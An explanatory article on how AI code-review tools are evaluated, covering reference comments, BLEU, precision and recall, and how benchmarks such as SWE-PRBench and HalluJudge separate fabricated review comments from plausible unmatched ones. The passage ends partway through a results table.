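# Fabricated comments in AI code review: how graders define them and tell them from plausible comments that match no human review

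## How AI code review works and how it is graded

In code review, a second programmer reads a change to a program before it takes effect. A project's code sits in a repository, a shared store that keeps every past version of every file. To change the code, a programmer edits a separate copy and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge that copy into the official version. Colleagues comment on the proposal and the author revises it, and this repeats until somebody merges the change or the project drops it. In its help page *About pull requests*, GitHub, the best-known site for hosting code, lists catching bugs early as the first reason to work this way. In *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026) say reviewers check that the change is logically correct, follows the project's standards and brings in no new risks.

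A review comment is a remark, often only a sentence or two, that a reviewer attaches to one line or several consecutive lines of a code change. On GitHub, the reviewer finishes the review by approving the change, requesting further changes, or leaving the comments without a verdict, according to GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request*.

Reviewers rarely reread the whole program. They work from a diff, a listing of the lines that the pull request adds and removes, with a few unchanged lines around them so that the reader can find the place. (Three unchanged lines is the default in GNU's *Unified Format*, the manual page for the usual layout.) Here is a small invented one, from the code of an online shop:

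```
-def total_price(items):
+def total_price(items, discount):
     subtotal = sum(item.price for item in items)
-    return subtotal
+    return subtotal - subtotal * discount / 100
```

The change removes the lines marked with a minus sign, adds those marked with a plus sign, and leaves the unmarked line as it was. The old code added up the prices in a customer's basket. The new code also accepts a percentage discount and subtracts it.

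Suppose two engineers at the shop review this change. One comments, "A discount over 100 gives a negative total." The other notices that the basket page, in a file outside the diff, still requests a total without supplying a discount, and that this request will now crash.

### What an AI reviewer receives and returns

An AI reviewer is a language model, usually with some software around it, that does the same job as a human reviewer. Demand for it comes from the volume of pull requests, which rose by 23% on GitHub in 2025 while review comments rose by only 0.35%, according to figures cited in *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's own data, more than half of about 518,000 merged pull requests that an AI tool had reviewed showed no human activity after the tool's review.

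The model always receives the diff, but what else it can read varies by product. "Context" here means everything the model can read: the diff, any other files in the prompt, and anything it can look up. GitHub states that its reviewer, Copilot code review, analyses the entire repository to understand a change, then posts comments and suggests fixes that the author can apply in a couple of clicks. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system in more detail. The system starts a separate model run for each changed file and gives it that file's diff, the review rules that apply, and tools for opening files, searching the code and reading the diffs of other files. The model alternates between reasoning and using the tools, and posts comments as it goes. A second model then compares each comment with the diff and deletes those that the diff contradicts.

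That last step exists because a language model can write a fluent remark about code that is not there. Li and colleagues consider such remarks especially damaging when mixed with good ones, because developers lose trust in the tool and can spend as much time vetting its comments as it was supposed to save. GitHub tells users to validate Copilot's feedback carefully and to have a human review the code as well.

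Now let an AI reviewer post three comments on the shop's diff.

- **The cap comment:** "Cap the discount at 100, or the shop will end up owing customers money."
- **The rounding comment:** "The result is not rounded. A 15% discount on an item priced at 19.99 gives 16.9915."
- **The coupon comment:** "`check_coupon()` returns false for an expired coupon, but this code ignores the result."

The cap comment makes the first engineer's point in other words. The rounding comment is verifiably true and describes an issue a shop would probably want to know about, but neither engineer mentioned it. The coupon comment refers to a function, `check_coupon()`, that doesn't exist in the diff or anywhere else in the repository.

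### Grading against reference comments

Evaluators can check AI-written code fairly directly by running it against a set of tests, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a review comment has no such test. Most evaluators therefore compare the AI's comments with human ones. They take pull requests that people have already reviewed, hide the human comments, let the AI review the same code, and measure how much the two sets of comments overlap. The human comments serve as the reference comments, though some evaluators use a list of validated findings instead. The shop's pull request has two reference comments, one about negative totals and one about the basket page.

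For several years, researchers graded generated comments by how closely their wording matched a human reviewer's. Li, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training*, assembled a large dataset of GitHub changes, each paired with one human comment, and kept only the earliest when a code fragment had several. They scored generated comments with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the short runs of words two texts share. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches*, show that BLEU can badly misjudge comments. In one case, a human wrote "We don't need super here" and a model wrote "Unnecessary call to super", which makes the same objection to the same code. Human raters gave the model's comment top marks, but BLEU gave it 17.53 out of 100. In another, the human's comment was "swallow?",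 a complaint about code that silently ignores an error, and the tool's was "stringbuilder?", which is unrelated. BLEU gave that pair 70.71 because both comments contain a question mark.

Having only one reference comment made matters worse, since a single change can deserve many different remarks. *CRScore* (Naik, Alenius and colleagues, 2025) describes a valid AI comment that scored 0.0458 because the human had picked a different problem in the same lines. *Previously on... Automating Code Review*, a 2025 review of the field, reports BLEU scores of 1% to 12% for comment generators, while people who read generated comments judged about half of them valid. When *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts to choose the better of two reviews, the review with the higher BLEU score matched their choice less often than chance would produce.

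Such measures don't test whether a comment is true, because they compare two pieces of text, neither of which is the code. Changing one word of the engineer's sentence about the shop can make it false: "A discount under 100 gives a negative total." By the standard formula, this version still has a BLEU score of about 59 against the original. The cap comment is correct and makes the engineer's point, but it would score close to zero because it shares only "discount" and "100" with the engineer's sentence.

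Newer evaluations replace the word count with a judge, either a language model or a person, who reads an AI comment beside the reference comments and decides whether they raise the same issue. Zeng and colleagues use a language model, and in the same experiment its decisions agreed with the experts' about as well as the experts' agreed with one another. Other evaluations still use people. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), two human judges worked independently, and each could credit an AI review with a human's concern only after copying out the passage that raised it.

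### Precision, recall and the shared bin

Once a judge has matched the AI's comments to the reference comments, graders calculate precision and recall. Precision is the share of the AI's comments that match a reference comment, and recall is the share of the reference comments that the AI matched. Zhang and colleagues phrase precision as "when this tool speaks, is it useful?" and recall as "of the issues that mattered, how many did the tool catch?"

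For the shop:

- precision = 1 matched comment ÷ 3 AI comments = 33%
- recall = 1 reference comment caught ÷ 2 reference comments = 50%

Evaluators often combine precision and recall into one number, F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here F1 is 40%, which would be high on a real benchmark. The best combination of tool and model that Zeng and colleagues tested had a precision of 16.65%, a recall of 23.18% and an F1 of 19.38%. In August 2026, OpenCodeReview scored 25.10% on a similar measure, using a different set of 200 pull requests with 1,505 reference comments.

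In the shop's case, a precision of 33% means that one of the AI's three comments matched a human reviewer's comment, not that the other two were wrong. The judge sorted comments only into matched and unmatched, and evaluators call every unmatched comment a false positive. The rounding comment, which points to a real flaw in the code, was counted the same way as the coupon comment, which sends the author of the pull request looking for a function that doesn't exist. Removing either comment would have raised precision to 50%, and replacing the rounding comment with a second fabrication would not have changed any score. Someone choosing between two tools on these scores could not tell a tool that notices more than the human reviewers from one that makes things up.

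Studies commonly count an AI comment that matches no reference as a false positive. Zeng and colleagues do this and also call the false positives "invalid suggestions", which the count alone can't establish. However, in half of their 1,000 pull requests, they found nothing that needed changing after searching later history for bugs the reviewers had missed and checking by hand, so an unmatched comment there is more likely to be a bad one. Zhang and colleagues also treat unmatched suggestions as false positives, but their reference is the set of problems developers went on to fix, not what reviewers wrote. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) is the most open about the difficulty. Its references were 150 errors planted in 30 documents and programs, and an AI reviewer that correctly pointed out a defect already present before the planting got a false positive for it.

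### The three labels of SWE-PRBench

A third label is meant to separate the rounding comment from the coupon comment. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, March 2026) is a clear example of this approach. It contains 350 merged pull requests from 65 open-source repositories, about 70% of them in Python. Kumar started with roughly 3,000 pull requests and kept only those with at least two substantive human comments. Because AI tools now comment on many public pull requests, Kumar also removed any in which they appeared to have written more than 30% of the comments. The reference comments are those human engineers wrote at the time, copied unaltered from GitHub.

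Each model receives the diff with a short summary of the change, and in some runs extracts from the surrounding code. It is instructed to report only issues that it can trace to a specific line of what it has been shown, and not to invent behaviour that is not visible there. It returns a list of issues, ideally four to six, each with a severity grade. Kumar ran eight models available in early 2026 on 100 of the pull requests, and none raised more than about 31% of the issues that the human reviewers had flagged.

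The judge is another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It gives every AI comment one of three labels:

- **CONFIRMED:** the comment raises the same underlying issue as a human comment, in the same part of the code, and calls for the same kind of change.
- **PLAUSIBLE:** the comment is a factually correct and reasonable observation about code the AI could see, but no human reviewer made it.
- **FABRICATED:** the comment refers to code that was not in the context, or makes a false claim about the code.

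Under this scheme, the cap comment is CONFIRMED, the rounding comment is PLAUSIBLE, and the coupon comment is FABRICATED. Other evaluators use different names, so the general terms below are "matched comment", "plausible unmatched comment" and "fabricated comment".

The extra label makes the judge's job harder. A judge needs only the list of human comments to see that the cap comment matches and the other two do not. But neither the rounding comment nor the coupon comment is on that list, so to tell them apart the judge has to read the code, work out what each comment claims about it, and decide whether the claim is true.

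## What makes a review comment fabricated

In an appendix to SWE-PRBench, Kumar lists four tests for the FABRICATED label, and a comment that meets any one of them gets the label. The CONFIRMED label is stricter because a comment has to meet every condition on a separate list.

Each test is only a few words long, so the judge has to decide partly for itself what the test means. Here are the four tests, each with a short name and an invented example comment on the shop's diff, which changed `total_price()` to accept a percentage discount.

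| Test | What the comment does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing code | Refers to code that was not in the context | "`check_coupon()` returns false for an expired coupon, but this code ignores the result." |
| False claim | Makes a factually incorrect claim | "This adds the discount to the subtotal." (The code subtracts it.) |
| Non-existent bug | Describes a bug that the code does not have | "An empty basket makes this function crash." (Python adds up an empty list to zero, so the function returns zero.) |
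| Invented name | Invents a method signature or a variable name | "`discount_rate` should default to zero." (The variable's name is `discount`.) |

A method is a function that belongs to a particular kind of object. Its signature is its name and the inputs it takes, and programmers often include the type of value it returns.

The tests overlap considerably. The coupon comment meets all four because `check_coupon()` is outside the context, the name is invented, the remark about expired coupons is false, and there is no ignored result to fix. Kumar's shorter definition, given earlier, covers only missing code and false claims. It leaves out little, because a comment that reports a non-existent bug makes a false claim about what the code does, and a comment about `discount_rate` wrongly implies that the variable exists.

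The missing-code test can also catch a comment that is entirely true. An AI reviewer that saw only the diff might correctly guess that the basket page still calls `total_price()` without a discount. The comment would still fail the test because it refers to code outside the context.

The test for non-existent bugs also catches some comments that the test for false claims would miss. For example, the comment "A discount of zero leaves the price unchanged, which is a bug" correctly describes what the code does, but it is wrong to call this a bug because the shop would want the price to stay the same. To reject the comment, a judge has to know what the code is for as well as what it does.

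A judge can settle some cases by searching for a name. For example, `check_coupon` and `discount_rate` don't occur in anything the AI reviewer received. But a missing name doesn't always mean the comment is fabricated. The comment may recommend moving the discount into a new function called `apply_discount()`, or it may mention `round()`, which is missing from the diff but is part of Python. A comment can also give a real function the wrong signature, for instance by claiming that `total_price()` takes a currency as its third input. To catch this, the judge has to check the function's definition.

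Comments that make false claims or report non-existent bugs often use only real names, so searching for those names doesn't reveal the error. To reject the comment about the empty basket, the judge has to know how Python sums an empty list and trace the result to the end of the function.

### Three real comments

In *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) labelled 792 review comments that three small language models had written about changes to GitHub projects. One change adds the constant `ORDER_PATH = "orderPath"` to a Java program. The model CCT5 commented, "I think this should be orderPath instead of orderPathKey." The new line already has `orderPath`, and `orderPathKey` appears nowhere in the diff.

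Searching for the name is enough to reject this comment. The bug it describes also doesn't exist, because the code already has the fix it asks for. The model may have copied the name's ending from two constants just above, whose values are `likeKey` and `matchKey`.

Liu and colleagues classify the comment as "input inconsistency", a category for comments that point out a problem the code does not have, ask for something it already does, or go against programming common sense. About a quarter of each model's comments fell into this category, and some of them would pass a search for the names they mention. For example, the model Qwen2.5 recommended passing `tlsClientConfig` to the function `d.dial`. Both names are in the diff, but the old and new versions of the line already do this.

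*HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which uses comments from the software company Atlassian's AI reviewer, contains a harder example. HalluJudge is a set of prompts that make a language model judge whether a review comment has support in the diff. The new code calls `getHeader` to fetch a piece of information sent with a web request, checks that the result is not null (that a value exists), and records its length. The AI reviewer advised replacing the null check with `isPresent()`, on the grounds that `getHeader` returns an `Optional`. An `Optional` is a Java wrapper that may or may not contain a value, and `isPresent()` checks whether it does. But `getHeader` returns a plain string, which has no such method, so the suggested code would not compile.

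Every name in that comment is real. `getHeader` and `Optional` are both in the diff, where the surrounding method returns an `Optional`, and `isPresent()` is a standard Java method. But the comment wrongly treats the result of `getHeader` as an `Optional`. The new code calls `length()` directly on that result, which works on a string but not on an `Optional`, so the result must be a string. The comment therefore meets the false-claim test. It arguably also meets the invented-name test, if a method's signature includes its return type.

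The third comment, also from Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, is a warning about SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form and the program runs them as part of its own query. The change only replaced one function with another so that the program fetches a user's record in the background instead of waiting for it. The AI reviewer objected that the code used `getUserId()` directly and recommended safer ways to build the query. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues call the comment hallucinated because the diff contains no query and does not change how the program accesses its database.

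It is less clear that the comment is false. The old line used `getUserId()` in the same way, so the comment is wrong that the change introduced the risk. But nobody can tell from the diff alone whether the risk exists, because that depends on how the function that fetches the record builds its query, and that code is elsewhere. The comment meets the missing-code test because it discusses that query.

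### Comments with several claims

So far each comment has stood or fallen as a whole, but a single comment can contain both true and false statements. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues handle this by splitting a comment C into claims and checking each claim c against the diff D:

- G(c) = 1 if something in D directly and fully supports c, and 0 otherwise.
- Hallucination(C, D) = 1 if G(c) = 0 for at least one claim c in C, and 0 otherwise.

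A partly correct claim scores 0. So does a claim that might be true but has no support in the diff, because G measures support, not truth. The warning about SQL injection therefore counts as hallucinated whether or not the database code is safe.

Suppose an AI reviewer writes this about the shop's diff: "`total_price()` now takes a discount, which it treats as a percentage. A discount over 100 makes the total negative. The old version rejected such discounts."

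| Claim | G(c) |
|---|---|
| The function now takes a discount | 1 |
| It treats the discount as a percentage | 1 |
| A discount over 100 makes the total negative | 1 |
| The old version rejected discounts over 100 | 0 |

The old version did not take a discount, so the last claim is false and, by this definition, the whole comment is hallucinated, just like the coupon comment. An author who acted on it would still fix a real bug.

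The same comment poses a different problem for SWE-PRBench because it fits two labels. It meets all the conditions for CONFIRMED, since it raises the first engineer's concern in the same file and would lead to the same change. It also contains a factually incorrect claim, which is enough for FABRICATED. Kumar's appendix does not rank the labels, so the judge has to choose.

HalluJudge's prompts ask for more than a yes or no. The judge gives each comment a score:

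- **0:** the diff supports every claim.
- **1:** the diff supports most of the claims, with minor inconsistencies.
- **2:** the diff supports some claims and not others.
- **3:** the diff supports very little of the comment.
- **4:** the claims have no support in the diff, or the diff contradicts them.

The shop comment would get a 1 or a 2, depending on whether the judge thinks the last sentence is a minor slip. The coupon comment would get a 4, like the `isPresent()` comment. The scale keeps a distinction that the formula loses, but converting the scores back into labels can remove it again. In one experiment, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues combined four versions of their prompt, and they describe a comment as hallucinated when at least two versions score it above zero, so a 1 counts as much as a 4.

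The one-bad-claim rule also penalises longer comments. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of lacking support, independently of the others. A comment with one claim then has a 5% chance of being labelled a hallucination, and a comment with four has about an 18.5% chance (1 − 0.95⁴). An AI reviewer that explains its reasoning will get more of these labels than one that writes a single blunt sentence, even if their claims are equally accurate.

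The strict rule still has some merit, because the author of a pull request does not know which of the four claims is false, and the three accurate ones make the false one easier to believe.

Liu and colleagues are nearly as strict. When parts of a comment deserve different labels, they give the whole comment the most severe one. In their example, a model said that one variable was a list of memory blocks and that the new line would overwrite the list with a single block. The annotators could not tell from the diff whether the variable was a list, so they marked that part "unsure". But the diff showed that the line would not overwrite the variable, so they labeled the whole comment for that error. If the comment had contained only the first part, it would have stayed "unsure", whereas under HalluJudge's formula it would have been a hallucination.

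One solution is to report two numbers. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, describe two measures for AI-written calls to software libraries: the average number of hallucinated elements per call and the share of calls that contain any. Graders of review comments could similarly report the number of false claims and the number of comments that contain any. Both numbers would still count all false claims equally, even though a false aside about the old version does much less harm than a false statement of the bug itself.

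Some comments are labeled fabricated even though they contain no false or unsupported claims. Under one of HalluJudge's prompts, the judge must also consider whether a comment stays within the scope of the change. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues explain that even a factually grounded statement may count as a hallucination if it brings in a speculative redesign or an unrelated security concern. Their formula would not count such a comment as a hallucination, and SWE-PRBench would label it PLAUSIBLE if the concern was reasonable.

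Liu and colleagues define hallucination even more broadly. They include any comment that fails to do the job of a review, such as one that correctly describes the change but raises no concern. Such comments made up 17.4% of those from one of their models, Llama 3.1. Excluding them would lower that model's hallucination rate from 46.2% to 28.8%. Neither study's hallucination rate is therefore a fabrication rate as Kumar uses the term.

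### Contradicting the code and adding to it

The `isPresent()` comment conflicts with the diff, while the warning about SQL injection mostly goes beyond it. Researchers who study AI-written summaries already have names for this difference. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues asked people to mark unsupported passages in one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. The paper calls a passage an intrinsic hallucination if it misuses material from the article. For example, one summary called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, when the article mentioned him only as a likely rival for the job. An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside the article, such as the first name "Nigel" for a politician called Zac.

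*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines the same terms by what a checker can establish. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, as when an article dates the approval of an Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021. Extrinsic hallucinations are statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts, and they can be true. One summary in the earlier study correctly gave the year of the mayoral election as 2016, although the article did not mention the year.

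By Ji and colleagues' definitions, the false-claim test in SWE-PRBench mostly catches intrinsic errors, and the missing-code test catches extrinsic ones. The terms are easy to confuse because Maynez and colleagues define them differently. Ji and colleagues would call the comment about `orderPathKey` intrinsic because the diff contradicts it, but Maynez and colleagues would call it extrinsic because the name came from outside the diff.

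Later authors moved the boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic again. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for hallucination in language models, widens "intrinsic" to include content that the input does not support. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues likewise describe unsupported review comments as a subtype of intrinsic error, with the SQL warning as their example. Ji and colleagues would call most such comments extrinsic. The terms are therefore useful only when authors state which definition they are using.

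How a grader treats extrinsic claims can matter more than how it treats contradictions. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in the model-written summaries they studied were wrong, which would have justified treating unverifiable statements as false. But those models were much weaker and were summarizing news, so the figure may not hold for a current model writing about code.

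Liu and colleagues let their annotators label a comment "unsure" instead of guessing. The label covered comments that needed checking outside the diff, such as whether a setting is off by default, and comments too vague to judge. Annotators gave it to 22% of CCT5's comments, 41% of Llama 3.1's and 43% of Qwen2.5's. Counting all of those as hallucinated would have raised Llama 3.1's hallucination rate from 46.2% to 87.5%. SWE-PRBench has no "unsure" label, so its judge must give every such comment a different label.

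### Whether a mistake should share a label with an invention

Work on hallucination about general knowledge often uses "fabricate" in its narrower, ordinary English sense of making something up. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) separates factual contradiction from factual fabrication. The claim that Thomas Edison invented the telephone is a contradiction rather than a fabrication, because both the man and the invention are real. An example of fabrication is the claim that the Eiffel Tower caused the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed.

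*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes fabrication as inventing information and presenting it as true. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (October 2026) still uses the distinction. That paper and Huang and colleagues also count unverifiable statements as fabrications, so the category is not limited to invented information.

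In these terms, `check_coupon()` and `orderPathKey` are fabrications, and the `isPresent()` comment is a contradiction that links two real things incorrectly. SWE-PRBench gives all three the same label.

Gao and colleagues argue for distinguishing mistakes from hallucinations. They call it a mistake when a model types `pritn` for `print`, and a hallucination when a model confidently uses `calculateSquareRoot()` from a library that has no such function. In their view, mistakes are relatively easy to spot and usually do limited harm, while hallucinations look plausible, often come with high confidence, and mislead people more.

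In code review, there are two further reasons to separate invention from misreading. Human reviewers also misread code, and people don't usually call that fabrication, so a high fabrication rate that includes misreadings may make an AI reviewer seem less honest than it is. The two problems also need different fixes. A company could use an automatic search to filter out many invented names before its tool posts anything, but the search would not catch misreadings. Someone who has only the combined rate cannot tell which problem to work on.

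But either kind of comment makes the developer who opened the pull request lose time looking for a problem that isn't there. The misreading may well waste more time, which is the opposite of what Gao and colleagues expect. Searching for `check_coupon()` and finding nothing takes seconds, whereas recognizing that the `isPresent()` comment is wrong takes some knowledge of Java or a failed attempt to compile the code.

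A grader also probably could not apply Gao and colleagues' distinction between hallucinations and mistakes, because it depends partly on how confident the model was and where the error came from, and the text of a comment shows neither. HalluJudge's longer explanation of the `isPresent()` comment gives two possible origins. The model may have assumed that `getHeader` works like similar methods in some modern libraries, which would be closer to invention. Or it may have confused `getHeader` with the surrounding method, which does return an `Optional`, and that would be a misreading. The comment would read the same in both cases. Gao and colleagues do not separate the two categories clearly themselves, since they list misuse of real functions and violations of logic flow as hallucinations but "wrong logic" as a mistake.

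A single label therefore seems reasonable for a score meant to reflect whether comments are worth reading. But the name "FABRICATED" is misleading, because readers will think of invented functions when the label also covers ordinary errors. Asking the judge to record which of the four tests a comment met would take little extra work and let readers separate most of the invented names from the rest.

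### Null checks, wrong lines and questions

Suppose a later change to the shop adds the last line of this function:

```
 def greeting(customer):
     if customer is None:
         return "Welcome"
+    return "Welcome back, " + customer.name
```

An AI reviewer comments on a Python function, "`customer` can be None here, so `customer.name` will crash." `None` is Python's null value. The crash can't happen, because the function has already returned "Welcome" if there is no customer. Every name in the comment is real, and missing null checks are a common bug. The comment still counts as FABRICATED in SWE-PRBench, because it makes a false claim and reports a non-existent bug. Under HalluJudge's formula it is hallucinated, and Liu and colleagues would class it as an input inconsistency. *HAD* (2025), which sets out a detailed taxonomy of hallucinations, attributes contradictions of the input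 largely to a failure to recall or understand it. That explanation fits this case much better than the idea that the reviewer made something up.

A correct comment on the wrong line is harder to classify. For example, the AI reviewer might attach the cap comment, which advises limiting the discount to 100, to the line that adds up the prices. The advice is sound, and the code's author would probably work out where it belongs. None of Kumar's four tests covers position, so the comment would probably not be labeled FABRICATED. HalluJudge's prompt has fields for the diff and the comment text but no separate one for a line number, so its judge might not detect the wrong position.

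Liu and colleagues did write rules for comments whose location is unclear. Their annotators try the changed lines first, unless the comment explicitly mentions other code. If a comment could refer to several places and is right about at least one of them, they do not count it as a hallucination. This seems fair for the cap comment, whose wording makes its target obvious. It is more generous to a comment such as "This line can produce a negative total", which is true of the last line of `total_price()` but false of the line that adds up the prices, as long as no price is negative. A rule that ignores position gives an AI reviewer credit for this comment even if the code's author reads it on the line where it is false.

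Suggestions and questions may not assert anything. "Why is this needed?", for example, cannot be true or false. Under HalluJudge's formula, a comment with no claims passes automatically because it has no claim that could fail. Liu and colleagues call a question uninformative if it only asks about the design or gives no reason for concern, and they keep that label separate from hallucination. In SWE-PRBench, such a question meets none of the tests for FABRICATED, but it hardly fits the definition of PLAUSIBLE either, which requires a "factually correct" engineering concern. Kumar's matching procedure still labels it PLAUSIBLE, as it does any comment that is neither matched nor fabricated.

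Most suggestions make an assumption that a judge can check. "Cap the discount at 100" assumes that the code has no cap yet, which is true. The `isPresent()` comment was also a suggestion, but its assumption about `getHeader` was false. Liu and colleagues describe a model that wrote, "I think we should use Trim() here as well," about code that already used `Trim()`. Questions can contain assumptions too. "Could `customer` be None here?" does not assume that it can be, so the author can answer no. But "Why does `total_price()` ignore the result of `check_coupon()`?" assumes that a nonexistent function exists, so it is just as fabricated as the coupon comment.

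## Code the reviewer was not shown

Under Kumar's missing-code test, a comment is fabricated if it "references code not in context". That phrase runs two questions together. One is whether the AI reviewer could see the code it wrote about. The other is whether that code exists and works as the comment describes. An AI reviewer can misread code in front of it, and it can also be right about code it has never seen. Suppose it receives only the shop's diff:

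| | True of the shop's code | False of the shop's code |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer could see the code | "A discount over 100 gives a negative total." | "This adds the discount to the subtotal." |
| The reviewer could not see the code | "The basket page still calls `total_price()` without a discount, so it will crash." | "`check_coupon()` returns false for an expired coupon, but this code ignores the result." |

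The comment about the basket page is the hard case. The AI reviewer can't have read that page, because it is in a file outside the diff. But the page does call `total_price()` without a discount, and the call will crash.

A reviewer can be right about code it was not shown by reasoning from the diff. The new `discount` input has no default value, so any call that leaves it out will fail, and a shop probably totals a basket on a basket page. The reviewer may also have learned about the project from public code in its training data. Kumar treats this as a risk to SWE-PRBench and reduces it by using recent pull requests and marking down the most popular repositories. However, a recent pull request often changes an old project, and a model may have learned much about the rest of that project in training.

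AI reviewers probably often guess correctly about code they were not shown. In *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), software engineers checked 1,505 review comments and recorded how much a reviewer needs to read to make each one. The diff was enough for 754, another 518 needed the whole file, and 233 needed other files or the pull request's title and description. Five models then reviewed the same changes with only the diff, title and description. GPT-5.2 still raised 43% of the issues in the group of 233, and Qwen3-Coder, the weakest of the five on that group, raised 18%.

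These figures may make the models look better than they are. The title and description could have been enough for some of the 233 comments, and all five models helped write the list they were later tested against. Graders should still expect to see comments like the one about the basket page regularly, and the existing schemes label them in three different ways.

### Support in the supplied text

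SWE-PRBench and HalluJudge compare a comment with the text supplied for the review. The diff doesn't show what the basket page does, so the comment about it counts as FABRICATED in SWE-PRBench and as hallucinated under HalluJudge's formula. It cannot be PLAUSIBLE, because Kumar reserves that label for comments grounded in visible code.

This is harsh on true comments, but it can be defended. A guess breaks Kumar's instruction not to invent behaviour even if it turns out to be right, and the author of the pull request can't tell right guesses from wrong ones without checking. A tool that states its guesses as facts will sometimes be wrong, and a grader who rewards the correct ones encourages more guessing.

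The rule fits badly with the reference comments, though, because human reviewers can open any file. The shop's second engineer made the same point about the basket page as the AI did. The AI's comment therefore meets every condition for CONFIRMED, none of which requires that the AI could see the code, but it also meets a test for FABRICATED. Comments that mix true and false claims can fit both labels too.

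The conflict could affect a fair number of comments. Kumar sorts the 350 pull requests by where a reviewer would find the evidence for an issue. The evidence is in the changed lines for 66.3% of them, in unchanged code in the same file for 21.4%, and in other files that depend on the changed ones for 12.3%. For the test of eight models, Kumar deliberately raised the last two groups to 40 and 20 pull requests out of 100. An AI reviewer that sees only the diff may be able to match the human comments on those 20 only by guessing.

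A reviewer can sometimes avoid the problem by wording its guess as a condition: "Any page that still calls `total_price()` without a discount will crash." The diff fully supports this comment, so the reviewer isn't claiming to know anything it doesn't. The comment is less useful than one that names the basket page, because the author still has to search for the calls.

A guess about unseen code can be marked incorrect even when it is phrased conditionally. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a change to the file-sharing program Nextcloud began using a component called `IConfig`. Claude Sonnet 4.5 commented that the code was "missing the `IConfig` import", the line near the top of a file that makes such a component available, and advised adding it "if not already present". Zhang and colleagues marked the comment incorrect. The model had not seen the top of the file. A text search had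 supplied three extra fragments of code, but these were a translation rule, the characters `function()` and a number. The diff's line numbers gave a reason for caution, since the excerpt began at line 47 of the old file and line 48 of the new one. The pull request had therefore added a line higher up, quite possibly the import.

Under HalluJudge's rule about scope, even a true comment can count as a hallucination. In every version of the prompt, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues define a misaligned comment as one that lacks support in the context, contradicts it, or refers to information that is "missing, irrelevant, or outside the scope" of it. The most elaborate version makes the judge follow four lines of reasoning before deciding. In one of them, the judge considers what the comment would need from outside the diff and whether its scope suits the change.

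"Scope" here covers both comments that go beyond the supplied text and comments that have little to do with the change. The comment about the basket page is the first kind, though it describes a direct effect of the change. An example of the second kind is "The line that adds up the prices would be easier to test as a separate function." The reviewer can see that line, and the remark may well be right, but it has little to do with adding a discount. A team might reasonably want its tool to hold back such suggestions, but counting them as hallucinations makes the hallucination rate a poor guide to how often the tool invents things.

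A judge who checks a comment only against the supplied text can also accept a false one. For example, the diff supports the cap comment's warning about discounts over 100. But if the page where staff enter discounts already rejects anything over 100, the function would never receive such a number. The warning would then be right about the function but wrong about the shop, and the judge could not tell from the diff.

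### Truth in the repository

The alternative is to ask whether a comment is true, regardless of what code the reviewer was shown. *CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test judges rather than reviewers. The judge receives one review comment, the proposed change and a copy of the repository, and must decide whether the comment is technically correct. It can search the code and run tests. Pan and colleagues point out that the answer may depend on code outside the change, such as the functions that call the changed code or the checks that protect it.

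By this standard, the comment about the basket page is correct and the coupon comment is not. Whether the cap comment is correct would depend on the page where staff enter discounts.

The judge's label doesn't depend on how the reviewer came to know something, because the file describing the judge's task doesn't include who wrote the comment or what they had read. A lucky guess therefore gets the same label as the result of a careful search. This suits a developer deciding whether to act on a comment, but it is less useful to a company choosing a tool, because a tool that guessed correctly on one pull request may not do so on the next.

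The judge's instructions include the sentence "Missing evidence is not proof of an error." Under HalluJudge's formula, by contrast, a claim without support in the diff fails automatically. CRJudgeBench is stricter about position, however, and counts a comment attached to the wrong file as false even if its statement is true of another file.

Labeling a comment true or false also requires facts that someone can establish. Some review comments depend on an outside service, an unwritten team convention or a conversation elsewhere, and a grader can't check those by searching the repository. Pan and colleagues removed comments that they could not assess reliably from the available material. Benchmark designers can leave such comments out, but someone grading an AI reviewer has to decide how to treat every comment it posts.

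### Suspended judgment

Liu and colleagues' "unsure" label exists for comments that the grader cannot settle. Their annotators saw the diff, the AI's comment and the comment that a human reviewer had written about the same code. They worked through a decision tree:

1. **Does the AI's comment make the same point as the human's?** If so, it is not a hallucination, and the annotators stop there.
2. **If not, does it clearly conflict with the code, with the job of reviewing, or with itself?** If it does, it is a hallucination, and the annotators record what kind. If they would have to check facts elsewhere to answer, they label it "unsure".
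3. **If there is no conflict, does it tell the author anything useful?** The annotators label it "informative" or "uninformative", and neither counts as a hallucination.

The order of the steps matters for the comment about the basket page. If the human comment made the same point, the AI's comment would pass at the first step, so the annotators would not ask whether the AI could see the page, and the conflict between CONFIRMED and FABRICATED would not arise. If no human had made the point, the annotators would go on to the second step and probably choose "unsure", because the diff neither shows the basket page nor rules out the crash.

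The first step seldom settled anything in practice. Liu and colleagues applied the tree to 264 comments from each of three models, and at most 1.5% of a model's comments matched the human's:

| Label | CCT5 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same point as the human comment | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Informative | 9.5% | 9.8% | 8.7% |
| Uninformative | 20.1% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
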